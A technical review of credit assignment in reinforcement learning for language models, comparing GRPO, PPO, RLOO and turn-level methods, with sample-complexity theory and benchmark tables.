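| Model | GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
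| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The gain was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose ordinary GRPO run collapsed, so much of that gain may come from greater stability. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the two changes together added 1.7 points, but scores fell on two of the six benchmarks. Balancing rewards also requires sampling more responses for each update, which could improve scores for other reasons. Keeping prompts together requires no extra samples, so its gains of 1.1 to 4.5 points are clearer evidence.

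### When updates fail to cancel

Cancellation needs both successes and failures. When Cheng and colleagues varied the proportion of correct responses, the difference in value between tokens whose probability rose and those whose probability fell shrank, and sometimes reversed, as the responses became nearly all wrong or nearly all right. The covariance formula suggests a reason. If one response in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, and everything found only in that response gets the same push, whether it is the decisive step or an odd turn of phrase.

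Chance can also give an irrelevant phrase a net weight in balanced groups. Suppose the phrase appears independently in each response with probability 1/2. In a group of two successes and two failures, its positive and negative weights fail to cancel with probability 5/8.

Weighting responses unequally causes a more systematic error. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, shows that it biases the gradient on the opening tokens that responses share. GRPO can introduce this bias by averaging over each response's length. If the two successes have 100 tokens each and the two failures have 200 each, a shared opening word gets 2/100 − 2/200 = +0.01 instead of zero. Sampling more responses would not remove this bias if successes are usually shorter.

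Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Design Conditions for Intra-Group Learning of Sequence-Level Rewards* by calling cancellation a necessary condition for a good algorithm. In the abstract of the first version, they argue that updates must be exchangeable across responses so that updates for frequent tokens with little bearing on the reward can cancel. They claim that two common mechanisms break this condition and that restoring it makes training more stable. The abstract of the second version omits the condition and presents a different method, which uses differences between responses to estimate credit for each step. The claim of necessity is therefore weak support for the hypothesis.

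Adding several rewards into one score can also hide the information that the filter needs. Suppose one database query selects the right column but has bad formatting, and another has good formatting but selects the wrong column. If each property earns 1 point, the two responses tie, so the model learns nothing from either. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) therefore gives each reward its own token weights. Its method feeds the response back to the model with and without the information behind one reward, and puts most of that reward's advantage on the tokens whose predicted probabilities change.

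*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) finds that in agent tasks, the reasoning tokens a model writes before acting can dominate GRPO's update, although a few actions mostly determine the outcome. On Sokoban, Sudoku and a simulated shopping site, models trained with equal token weights often reached a useful level of performance and then declined. Giving the action tokens more weight either prevented the decline or helped the model recover, so cancellation was evidently not enough in the equal-weight runs.

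### Correlation within a batch

Within one update, a token can become more likely only because it accompanies a good choice. Suppose the model writes "therefore" nine times in ten after 0.15 and "so" nine times in ten after 1.5, and neither word affects the answer. In the four responses, "therefore" could easily appear alongside every 0.15 and get the same net weight as 0.15, +1.

Counting words exaggerates the problem, because the gradient also depends on how probable each word was. After 0.15, "therefore" has a probability of 0.9, so writing it contributes 0.1 to the gradient for its logit, and writing something else contributes −0.9. Over many samples these contributions cancel: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The program draws each token at random given the text before it, much as a randomized trial assigns treatments, so the average gradient reflects what the token causes. A single batch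 contains too few draws to guarantee that its gradient will do the same.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, test directly which spans of reasoning affect the answer. They mask a span, measure how far the probability of the answer drops, and give more weight to spans that cause a large drop. Like OAR, their method measures a span's influence on the answer, not on the chance that the answer is correct.

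### Which tokens can carry credit

A token can matter only if the model could have written something else. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, express this as a bound:

I(aₜ; R | sₜ) ≤ H(aₜ | sₜ)

The left side is the average information that the next token gives about the final reward. The right side is the token's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. In the percentage example, the choice of multiplier has an entropy of 0.92 bits and gives 0.66 bits of information about success. If the model chose evenly among ten equally good opening tokens, the entropy would be 3.3 bits and the information zero. A token with high entropy may therefore deserve credit, but its entropy doesn't show that it does, or whether to encourage or discourage it.

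He, Wu and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only one group of tokens at a time, divided by entropy and by whether the response succeeded. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024. For successful responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average accuracy as training on high-entropy tokens. For failed responses, training on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy tokens.

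These results fit the cancellation hypothesis, in which uncertain tokens interact most. But near-certain tokens also have small gradient terms, so training on them would be slower even if they deserved equal credit. Selecting only the most uncertain tokens can also weaken the pattern. Cheng and colleagues found that the difference in value between rising and falling tokens was largest when they included the top 40 per cent by entropy, and smaller for narrower selections.

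### Learning to judge steps from final verdicts

If a shared advantage can favour useful tokens, it should also teach intermediate skills that are not directly rewarded. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with models that check mathematical solutions. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward depends only on the verdict, but GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token, including the step labels.

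They trained on 3,200 solutions and tested on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, higher than all the trained step scorers in the comparison. A log-ratio model of the kind used in PRIME, trained on 197,000 solutions with outcome labels, scored 41.5. That model started from the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which scored 77.7 with the new method.

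This is probably because checks that find real errors are more likely to lead to a correct verdict, so good checks correlate with a positive advantage. Written reasoning seems essential. In the first pass through the data, the Instruct model's ProcessBench score rose by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them without reasoning first.

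Fan and colleagues also give a lower bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the verdict − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the steps are known

Suppose the verdict starts as a coin toss (1 bit of uncertainty), the trained model is wrong 10 per cent of the time (0.47 bits), and the steps fully determine the verdict (0 bits). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But knowing only whether the steps contain an error would satisfy this bound. The evidence that the model learns where the error is comes from ProcessBench, not the theorem.

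*Is PRM Necessary?* reports a related effect in which models trained only to solve mathematics problems also became better at judging steps. This training setup is closer to ordinary GRPO, but a model's ability to recognise a bad step doesn't prove that the algorithm gave each step the right credit during training.

Step judgements can also fail to improve along with verdicts. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, its verdicts improved quickly, but its step judgements peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without finding the error. Gains were smaller on agent tasks, where accuracy in finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which may leave no wrong step to find.

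## How many more samples response-level feedback needs in theory

A noisy gradient shows that one algorithm uses its samples inefficiently, but another algorithm might learn more from the same scores. Theorists therefore study sample complexity, the number of samples the best possible algorithm would need to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum. They prove an upper bound by showing that some algorithm succeeds with a given number of samples, and a lower bound by showing that every algorithm fails with fewer than some number.

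Most of the results compare a learner that receives the reward for every step with one that receives only the sum. Under the zero-reward assumption, both receive the same information, so there is no gap between them. The comparison matters when steps have hidden rewards of their own, as He and colleagues assume.

### Learning from a fixed set of responses

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies a learner with a fixed dataset. Each episode has H steps, called the horizon, and a step can be a token or a line of reasoning. The score is the sum of the step rewards and lies between 0 and 1.

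With either kind of feedback, the data must include the sorts of choices that a new policy would make. The coverage number C measures this. It is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of

P(the new policy reaches the state and takes the action) / P(the data-collecting policy does)

A stricter version compares the probabilities of whole episodes. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the state records only the number of the step. The data come from random choices, and the new policy always goes left. It goes left at each step twice as often as the data-collecting policy, so C is 2. But it produces the sequence of 20 lefts about a million times as often. A learner that sees only total scores might seem to need the stricter kind of coverage. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough, using the following method:

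1. Split the dataset into two halves.
2. On the first half, choose the step-reward function whose sums best match the scores, by least squares.
3. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Run any algorithm designed for step rewards.

For a policy with coverage number C, the fitted function misjudges the average reward by at most a constant times

H^1.5 × √( C log(N/δ) / n )

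where n is the number of episodes, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. An error below ε therefore takes on the order of H³C log(N/δ)/ε² episodes. In the worst case, a learner with step rewards also needs about C/ε². Hiding the step rewards therefore costs at most a polynomial factor in the horizon, which is a power of H, instead of an exponential one such as 2^H.

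The method needs coverage of every policy the learner might choose. A more cautious version, which assumes the worst about poorly covered policies, needs coverage only of the best policy.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. This supports the claim that final scores contain enough information, but it doesn't show that algorithms can ignore individual steps, because their method assigns credit by dividing each score among the steps before it trains a policy.

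### Why errors in the fitted rewards cancel

The fitted function might score one step 0.2 too high and a later one 0.2 too low, which leaves the total correct. A new policy that took the first step without the second would then look better than it is.

The proof rules this out for well-covered policies. In a Markov decision process, what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the episode got there. Suppose options A and B lead to the same state, and the fitted function overrates A by 0.2 but is right about B. The same later steps follow both options, so an error there can't correct the total for A without making the total for B wrong. Some predicted totals would be off, which would increase the least-squares error. A function that fits the totals must therefore make nearly the same error on every common route into a state and the opposite error on every common route out. These errors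 still cancel if a new policy combines familiar steps in a new way.

The argument can fail at states where the errors vary a lot. Such states are rare in the data, and at most C times as common under the new policy. One could occur at any of the H steps, which multiplies the bound by H. The small errors left at each step can also add up, which multiplies the error by up to H and its square by up to H². The mean squared error under the new policy is therefore at most a constant times H³C times the mean squared error in the data.

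### What a polynomial factor means for text

H³ is 1,000 for ten reasoning steps and 64 billion for 4,000 tokens, and the proof has a further constant of 7,425. These figures are upper bounds for the worst case and don't predict how much data a real task needs. But when each token counts as a step, response-level feedback can still need far more samples and be "no harder up to polynomial factors".

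The H³ factor is unnecessary for plain text. The state is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and the state before the last token contains almost the whole response. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of single steps therefore reduces to coverage of whole responses. If the new policy is at most C times as likely as the old one to write any given response, the mean squared error under the new policy is at most C times that under the old one, whatever the response length.

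The difficulty is then that C can be very large. If the new model makes every token of a 500-token response 1.1 times as probable, it makes the whole response about 5 × 10²⁰ times as probable. Step rewards don't remove this problem in the worst case, because the lower bound of C/ε² applies to them too.

The guarantee also covers pairwise preferences, including training with DPO, but the error bound gains a factor of Ve^(2V), where V is the range of the rewards. For V = 5 this factor is about 110,000, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of the factor. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential part to the standard preference model, because when one response is much better than the other, nearly every comparison comes out the same way and gives little information about the size of the difference.

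### Any policy's advantage can serve as a step reward

The second result of Jia and colleagues concerns learners that can sample continuations. Take any policy μ, such as an older or weaker model, and reward each step with its advantage under μ. For any other policy π,

J(π) − J(μ) = E[ Σₜ A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the average is over episodes from π. Since J(μ) is fixed, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward. For text, this is potential-based shaping, with μ's value as the potential.

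Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step with Q^μ, the policy μ's expected score after that step, can select a policy whose average reward is at least ⅓ below the best. In an invented example, a safe first step leads to success 60 per cent of the time, whatever follows. A risky first step always succeeds if the right second step follows and always fails otherwise. μ picks each first step half the time, but after the risky one it picks the right second step only one time in ten.

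| Reward for each step | Safe route | Risky route with the right second step |
|---|---|---|
| Q^μ | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Advantage under μ | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |
| True expected score | 0.6 | 1 |

Scoring with Q^μ favors the safe route because it counts that route's 0.6 twice. The risky route scores higher when advantages are used instead, by the true difference of 0.4.

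A program can estimate these advantages from continuations by μ, then fit a reward model to the estimates to avoid generating new continuations for every response. But the guarantee for estimated advantages is weak for text. The possible loss grows with H and with a coverage number that covers all possible policies. For each possible response, there is a policy that always produces it, so this number is at least as large as the number of possible responses.

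A valid step reward may also be only slightly more useful than the final score alone. If μ almost never succeeds, its advantages stay close to zero until the end of the episode.

### Learning by trying new responses

GRPO and PPO collect new responses as they train. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this online setting. Instead of the coverage of a given dataset, it uses coverability, the coverage number of the best possible dataset for the candidate policies.

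Their algorithm fits step rewards and values to the observed scores, favouring fits that predict a high reward. It runs the policy that looks best under the chosen fit, adds the results to its data and repeats. It needs on the order of C_cov × d × H³/ε² episodes, where C_cov is the coverability and d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is about H times the guarantee for a comparable algorithm that receives step rewards. The algorithm must fit the reward and value functions together. If it fits the rewards first and explores afterwards, it can get stuck on policies that never produce the data needed to correct its mistake.

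For deterministic tasks such as plain text generation, a simpler version fits only a value function, by matching each score to a sum of differences between values. Its guaranteed bound on the number of samples grows with H⁴. Both versions search for an optimistic function among all the candidates, which is very different from how GRPO works, so their guarantees can't be used to estimate how many samples GRPO needs.

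Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from final scores can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. They construct two-step tasks in which the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs roughly d²/ε² episodes, while any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Since the tasks have only two steps, long episodes do not cause this gap.

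Adding two rewards can hide information that each gives separately, as an invented example shows. The learner picks a direction in d-dimensional space, and x is the cosine of the angle between that direction and a hidden target direction. The first step earns 0.4 + 0.4x, and the second earns 0.4 − 0.4x or 0.2, whichever is larger.

| Choice | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
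| Opposite the target, x = −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| At right angles, x = 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 60 degrees away, x = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| On target, x = 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The first reward changes whenever the direction changes, so without noise a learner can work out the target from d well-chosen tries. The total, however, stays at 0.8 until the learner happens to try a direction within 60 degrees of the target. In 100 dimensions, a random direction is that close about once in 20 million tries.

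### A claimed gap of n/ln n

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), claims that for chains of n reasoning steps, learning from final answers takes on the order of n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels. That would be about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The claim is about training a verifier to judge whether a chain reaches the right answer, not about training a policy. It assumes that different models can give the same distribution of answers while reasoning differently.

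The proof does not support the claim. The main text bounds the verifier's error after T examples, with D as a measure of the problem's complexity:

- With step labels, the error is at most D × n × ln(T/n) / T.
- With final answers, the error is at least D × n × ln(T) / T.

Both bounds contain n, so it cancels in their ratio. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the ratio is 9.2/6.2, or about 1.5.

The heading of the longer proof in the appendix gives a different result, T/log T, which depends on the number of examples rather than the length of the chain. By the proof's own estimates, the number of examples needed is proportional to n log(1/δ)/δ with step labels and n/δ with final answers, where δ is now the target error. Final answers would then need fewer examples than step labels when the target error is small.

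In the argument for the claimed gap, n models give the same distribution of final answers, but each has one unusually error-prone step, in a different place. That step is hard to locate from the answers, but a verifier that judges only whether a chain reaches the right answer doesn't have to locate it.

Guo also reports an experiment on MATH in which verifiers trained on final answers needed 4.8 times as many examples to reach 15 per cent error as those trained on step labels. The formula predicts 5.4 times, or 4.1 after an adjustment for wrong labels. This is some evidence that step labels help to train verifiers, but the experiment used only one average chain length (14.3 steps), so it can't show how the gap grows with n.

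### Why the results need not conflict

| Setting | What the learner produces | Extra cost of seeing only the final result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Policy | At most a factor of about H³ | The data cover the candidate policies |
| New episodes, low coverability | Policy | A factor of about H between the guarantees | One dataset could cover the candidate policies |
| New episodes, high coverability | Policy | Can be exponential in d, even with two steps | Step rewards have a structure that the total hides |
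| Labelled reasoning chains | Verifier | n/ln n claimed but not proved | Models can reach the same answers by different steps |

Guo points out that a gap of n/ln n would be compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, because the gap is at most polynomial in the length.

The exponential gap is compatible with both upper bounds because both bounds include a coverage number, which can be exponential. In the hidden-direction example, each candidate policy picks a different direction, and no dataset of reasonable size covers them all. Step rewards let the learner infer the value of directions it has never tried, so it doesn't need that coverage.

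Pre-training can make a language model's coverage much better than the number of possible responses suggests. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p. A policy that writes only the model's correct responses, in the same proportions, writes each of them 1/p times as often, so its coverage number is 1/p, however long the responses are. This is 20 for a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time, and a million for one that it solves once in a million attempts. Final scores are practical to learn from in the first case. In the second, almost every response scores zero, and step rewards could help greatly if they were given for partial progress before the model had ever found a complete solution.

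## Direct comparisons across batch sizes, task lengths and units of credit

Sample-complexity theorems describe what the best possible algorithm could learn from final scores. They don't predict how well PPO and GRPO will perform with the few hundred or few thousand responses per update that a developer has the compute to generate. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a study from Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, tests this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

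### One objective, different advantages

Earlier comparisons of PPO with GRPO typically used a single batch size (the number of responses per update). These runs vary the batch size and give both methods the same objective. The objective weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the system that sampled the response, and drops any token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. GRPO computes advantages from groups of up to 16 responses to one prompt, while PPO samples one response per prompt and uses its critic to compute them.

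A batch of 4,096 responses therefore covers 256 prompts for GRPO and 4,096 for PPO. This difference probably doesn't explain the results, because a separate measurement showed that no other group size would have given GRPO a much better gradient direction at that batch size.

| | Simulated control | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
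| Longest episode | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates per run | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks are Pendulum, where the network swings a pole upright, and HalfCheetah, where it controls a simulated runner. In the mathematics tasks, a response receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. In the terminal tasks, an agent types shell commands in a sandbox, and hidden tests score the sandbox's final state.

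PPO ran in up to three versions. Each adjusts λ to the response length, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. A lower α means more bootstrapping. With α = 0.1, the full-length estimate has a weight of about 0.00005 at the first token of a long response, so this version depends almost entirely on the critic there.

### Results for language models

The table gives the average test score in per cent, over five benchmarks in mathematics and two in the terminal tasks.

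| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | Not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
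| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | Not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | Not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

A method counts as leading if its mean is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference. In mathematics, GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped PPO (α = 0.1) from a batch size of 1,024 upward. It catches up with PPO with α = 0.5 at 1,024 and with α = 1.5 at 256, but doesn't overtake either version. In the terminal tasks, PPO leads at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and all three methods tie at 2,048.

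PPO with α = 0.5 has the best mathematics score, or comes within 0.2 points of it, at every batch size. The common claim that GRPO beats PPO when samples are plentiful therefore holds here only when PPO relies too heavily on its critic.

Batch size made more difference than the algorithm. GRPO gained 8 points in mathematics when the batch size rose from 4 to 1,024, while the largest gap between methods at any one batch size was 2.7 points. But every run made the same number of updates, so a run with a batch size of 4 trained on about 3,200 responses and a run with 4,096 trained on about 3.3 million. Comparisons between algorithms at the same batch size are fair, but the results don't show whether a few large updates are better than many small ones on the same data.

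The terminal results are less certain because each setting had only one training run. Their standard errors come from testing the same trained model eight times, so they don't include variation between training runs. PPO's largest lead, 5.9 points, is well above the usual difference between repeated mathematics runs, and both versions of PPO lead at both smaller batch sizes. The tie at a batch size of 2,048 comes from three runs in total.

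PPO also had help that GRPO lacked. Its critic was trained in advance and given extra information, which was a worked solution in mathematics and the hidden tests and target state in the terminal tasks. In mathematics, the extra information made little difference. At the last token, the informed critic explained 97 per cent of the variance in rewards, compared with 53 per cent for an ordinary critic, but average test scores with the two critics differed by at most 0.3 points. That check used α = 1.5, where critic errors do the least damage. There was no such check for α = 0.1 or for the terminal tasks, so it is unclear how much of PPO's lead on the terminal tasks depends on the critic's access to the hidden tests.

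### Results for the control tasks

The control tasks have far more runs and a wider range of lengths. Each cell shows the batch size from which GRPO matches or beats PPO, or "PPO" if PPO still led at the largest batch.

| Task and actions per episode | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
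| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO | PPO |

GRPO usually needs larger batches to catch up with PPO when episodes are longer, and also on the more complicated task. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, two versions of PPO still led GRPO at 65,536 episodes per update.

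These runs also test RLOO. The GRPO version in the table does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages equal RLOO's apart from a constant factor. The optimizer took steps of fixed size, so this factor had no effect. All updates used fresh samples.

For a language model with a checker, though, the control results probably overstate what a critic can do. In the control tasks, the environment computes a reward for every action, and the training program adds these up and gives only the total at the end, as He and colleagues' theorem assumes. The critic also receives the total earned so far as an input, so it can subtract past rewards that remain as noise in GRPO. Mathematics has no hidden step rewards, so a critic there has no running total to subtract.

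The critic helped almost entirely as a baseline, and bootstrapping added practically nothing to PPO with α = 1.5. PPO with λ = 1, which does no bootstrapping, scored within 0.004 of that version at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why the order changes with batch size

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* explains the crossover by the direction of the gradient. Common optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the gradient's overall size, so a method does well if its update points in the right direction. Two numbers describe a method:

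- **Alignment, c:** the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- **Noise scale, ν:** the variance of the gradient estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

The expected cosine between the gradient of a batch of B responses and the true gradient is then approximately

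c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch shrinks the noise term ν/B towards zero, but it can't raise the result above the alignment c. RLOO has an alignment of 1, as does GRPO when it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A critic usually lowers the noise, but its errors can bias the direction of the average gradient when the algorithm bootstraps.

In a hypothetical case, PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 10,000.

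| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 15,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives the batch size at which they cross:

B* = (c_PPO² × ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² × ν_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

Here that is (0.64 × 10,000 − 1 × 1,000) / (1 − 0.64) = 5,400 / 0.36 = 15,000.

If a PPO that bootstraps less had an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 2,000, the crossover would move to a batch size of about 72,000, beyond most developers' budgets. With no bootstrapping at all, the alignment is 1 and the curves never cross, though they become too close to tell apart in large batches. A bad critic can also make PPO worse than GRPO at every batch size. With an alignment of 0.8, PPO's noise scale has to be below 64 per cent of GRPO's for the critic to help even in the smallest batches.

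The formula fits the control tasks well. The study estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes and compared it with the gradients of smaller batches. The median error in the predicted cosine was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every measured checkpoint, and heavy bootstrapping turned the gradient further from the true one as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, its critic did not reduce the noise either.

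There are no such measurements for the language-model runs. The link is also weaker there because those runs reuse slightly old samples and average over tokens, and AdamW rescales each parameter separately. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the direction of its average gradient. The pattern of results is the same, but other causes could produce it.

### How noise grows with length

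The study also derives a limit on the noise. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from one response is its reward times the sum of its tokens' gradient terms. Each term averages zero given the text before it, so terms from different tokens are uncorrelated, and the average squared size of the sum is the sum of the average squared sizes. If each of these is at most C and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance for a response of H tokens is at most

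C × H

The limit on the noise scale also grows in proportion to H, provided the true gradient doesn't shrink as responses get longer. If both methods' noise scales doubled, the crossover in the invented case would move from 15,000 to 30,000.

The limit allows slower growth, and the measurements show it in longer episodes. GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 447 to 533 in Pendulum as episodes went from 5 to 25 to 200 actions, and from 144 to 1,949 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. The eightfold increase in length from 25 to 200 actions raised the noise scale by factors of only 1.2 in Pendulum and 2.1 in HalfCheetah. A developer who moves from 4,000-token to 32,000-token responses should expect more noise, but these figures don't justify multiplying the batch size by eight.

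### Compute

A critic reduces total compute only if it saves more on sampling than its own training uses. It did so on the terminal tasks at small batch sizes. PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch of 128 scored 33.8 and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed a batch of 512 to reach 32.9, which took an estimated 342 GPU-hours.

The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours spent training the critic beforehand, which all PPO runs shared. A developer planning a single run would need about 141 hours in total, still well under half of GRPO's. The estimates also exclude the processors that run the sandboxes. GRPO's run used 102,400 episodes and PPO's used 25,600, so if each episode cost another 50 cents in tool fees, PPO would save a further $38,400.

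GRPO and PPO scored the same at a batch size of 2,048, but GRPO needed 18 to 29 per cent less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with a batch size of 1,024 had the highest average score of all the runs and used less compute than any run with a larger batch.

### Credit for whole turns

An agent writes a response, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call, and the environment reacts only when the response is complete. Papers call this response a turn, a step or an action. Several groups argue that it is the natural unit of credit, because individual tokens change nothing outside the model.

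The choice of unit doesn't change the average gradient if the weights are exact. It matters for GAE, which multiplies later changes in the value estimate by λ once per unit. With λ = 0.95 and 300 tokens per turn, a change ten turns later has essentially no effect on a token's weight if GAE counts tokens. If GAE counts turns instead, the same change is multiplied by 0.60.

*CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs GAE from turn to turn. Its critic predicts the value just before each turn, and all tokens in the turn share one advantage. CAPO also gives each turn one policy ratio. GSPO's geometric mean keeps the product of the token ratios from becoming extreme, but long turns are then almost never clipped. CAPO instead sums the logarithms of the token ratios, corrected for the batch average, and divides by the square root of the number of tokens. The sum of independent deviations typically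 grows with that square root, so long and short turns reach the clipping limits about equally often.

The comparison of CAPO with other methods used two Qwen3 models, 128 episodes per update and three training seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, which requires searching Wikipedia; ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks; and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. GiGPO is a critic-free method that adds a local comparison to the one GRPO makes. It groups steps that start from the same observation in different episodes and compares their outcomes.

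| Method | Unit of credit | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Episode | 56.3 | 75.7 | 42.6 |
| GRPO | Episode | 56.6 | 81.4 | 44.2 |
| PPO | Token | 56.8 | 76.4 | 46.0 |
| GiGPO | Episode and step | 58.1 | 88.6 | 50.0 |
| CAPO | Turn | 64.1 | 92.9 | 58.2 |

Much of CAPO's lead over PPO comes from its new ratio. With turn-level credit and ordinary token ratios, the model reached 84.3 per cent on ALFWorld, about halfway between PPO and CAPO. Loosening CAPO's clipping limits from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered its score by 9.3 points, more than switching to turn-level credit had added in that comparison.

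Wang and colleagues also isolate the unit of credit. They keep λ at 1 and compare task scores on WebShop with three discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | GAE over tokens | GAE over turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| 0.99 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| 0.95 | 63.0 | 73.5 |

Although these settings are described as matched, a γ of 0.99 discounts the reward far more in the token column than in the turn column. The average episode in the token column has about 250 generated tokens, so a final reward shrinks to about 8 per cent of its size by the time it reaches the first token. In the turn column, an episode has about five turns, and the reward keeps 95 per cent. Only in the first row do the two settings differ only in the unit of credit, and the gap there is 1.1 points, about one standard deviation of CAPO's score across seeds. Turn-level credit makes a moderate discount usable, but these figures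 offer little evidence that it is better than token-level credit when neither uses a discount.

### Turns and tokens together

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, use both units. One critic with two output layers predicts a value before each turn and a value before each token. The weight on a token is

turn advantage + α × (token advantage − average token advantage in the turn)

where α is now a scale that they set separately for each task. Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.3, and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so with α = 1 the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. These still average 0.3. The turn advantage decides how much credit the turn gets as a whole, and the token advantages only divide it.

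With Qwen2.5-7B, VETTA reached 95.5 per cent on ALFWorld and 76.0 on WebShop. The best alternative on ALFWorld was Turn-PPO, which gives credit to whole turns and reached 94.3 per cent. The best alternative on WebShop was GiGPO at 75.2, compared with 74.8 for a token-level PPO. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, turn-level credit reached 78.1 per cent with sparse rewards, token-level credit reached 35.4, and VETTA reached 84.9.

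A controlled test on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model shows how hard it is to compare the units fairly.

| Credit for the model | Critic trained on both values | Critic trained on one value |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 67.4 | 44.8 |
| Turn | 59.8 | 68.0 |
| Turn plus centred token | 72.8 | Not applicable |

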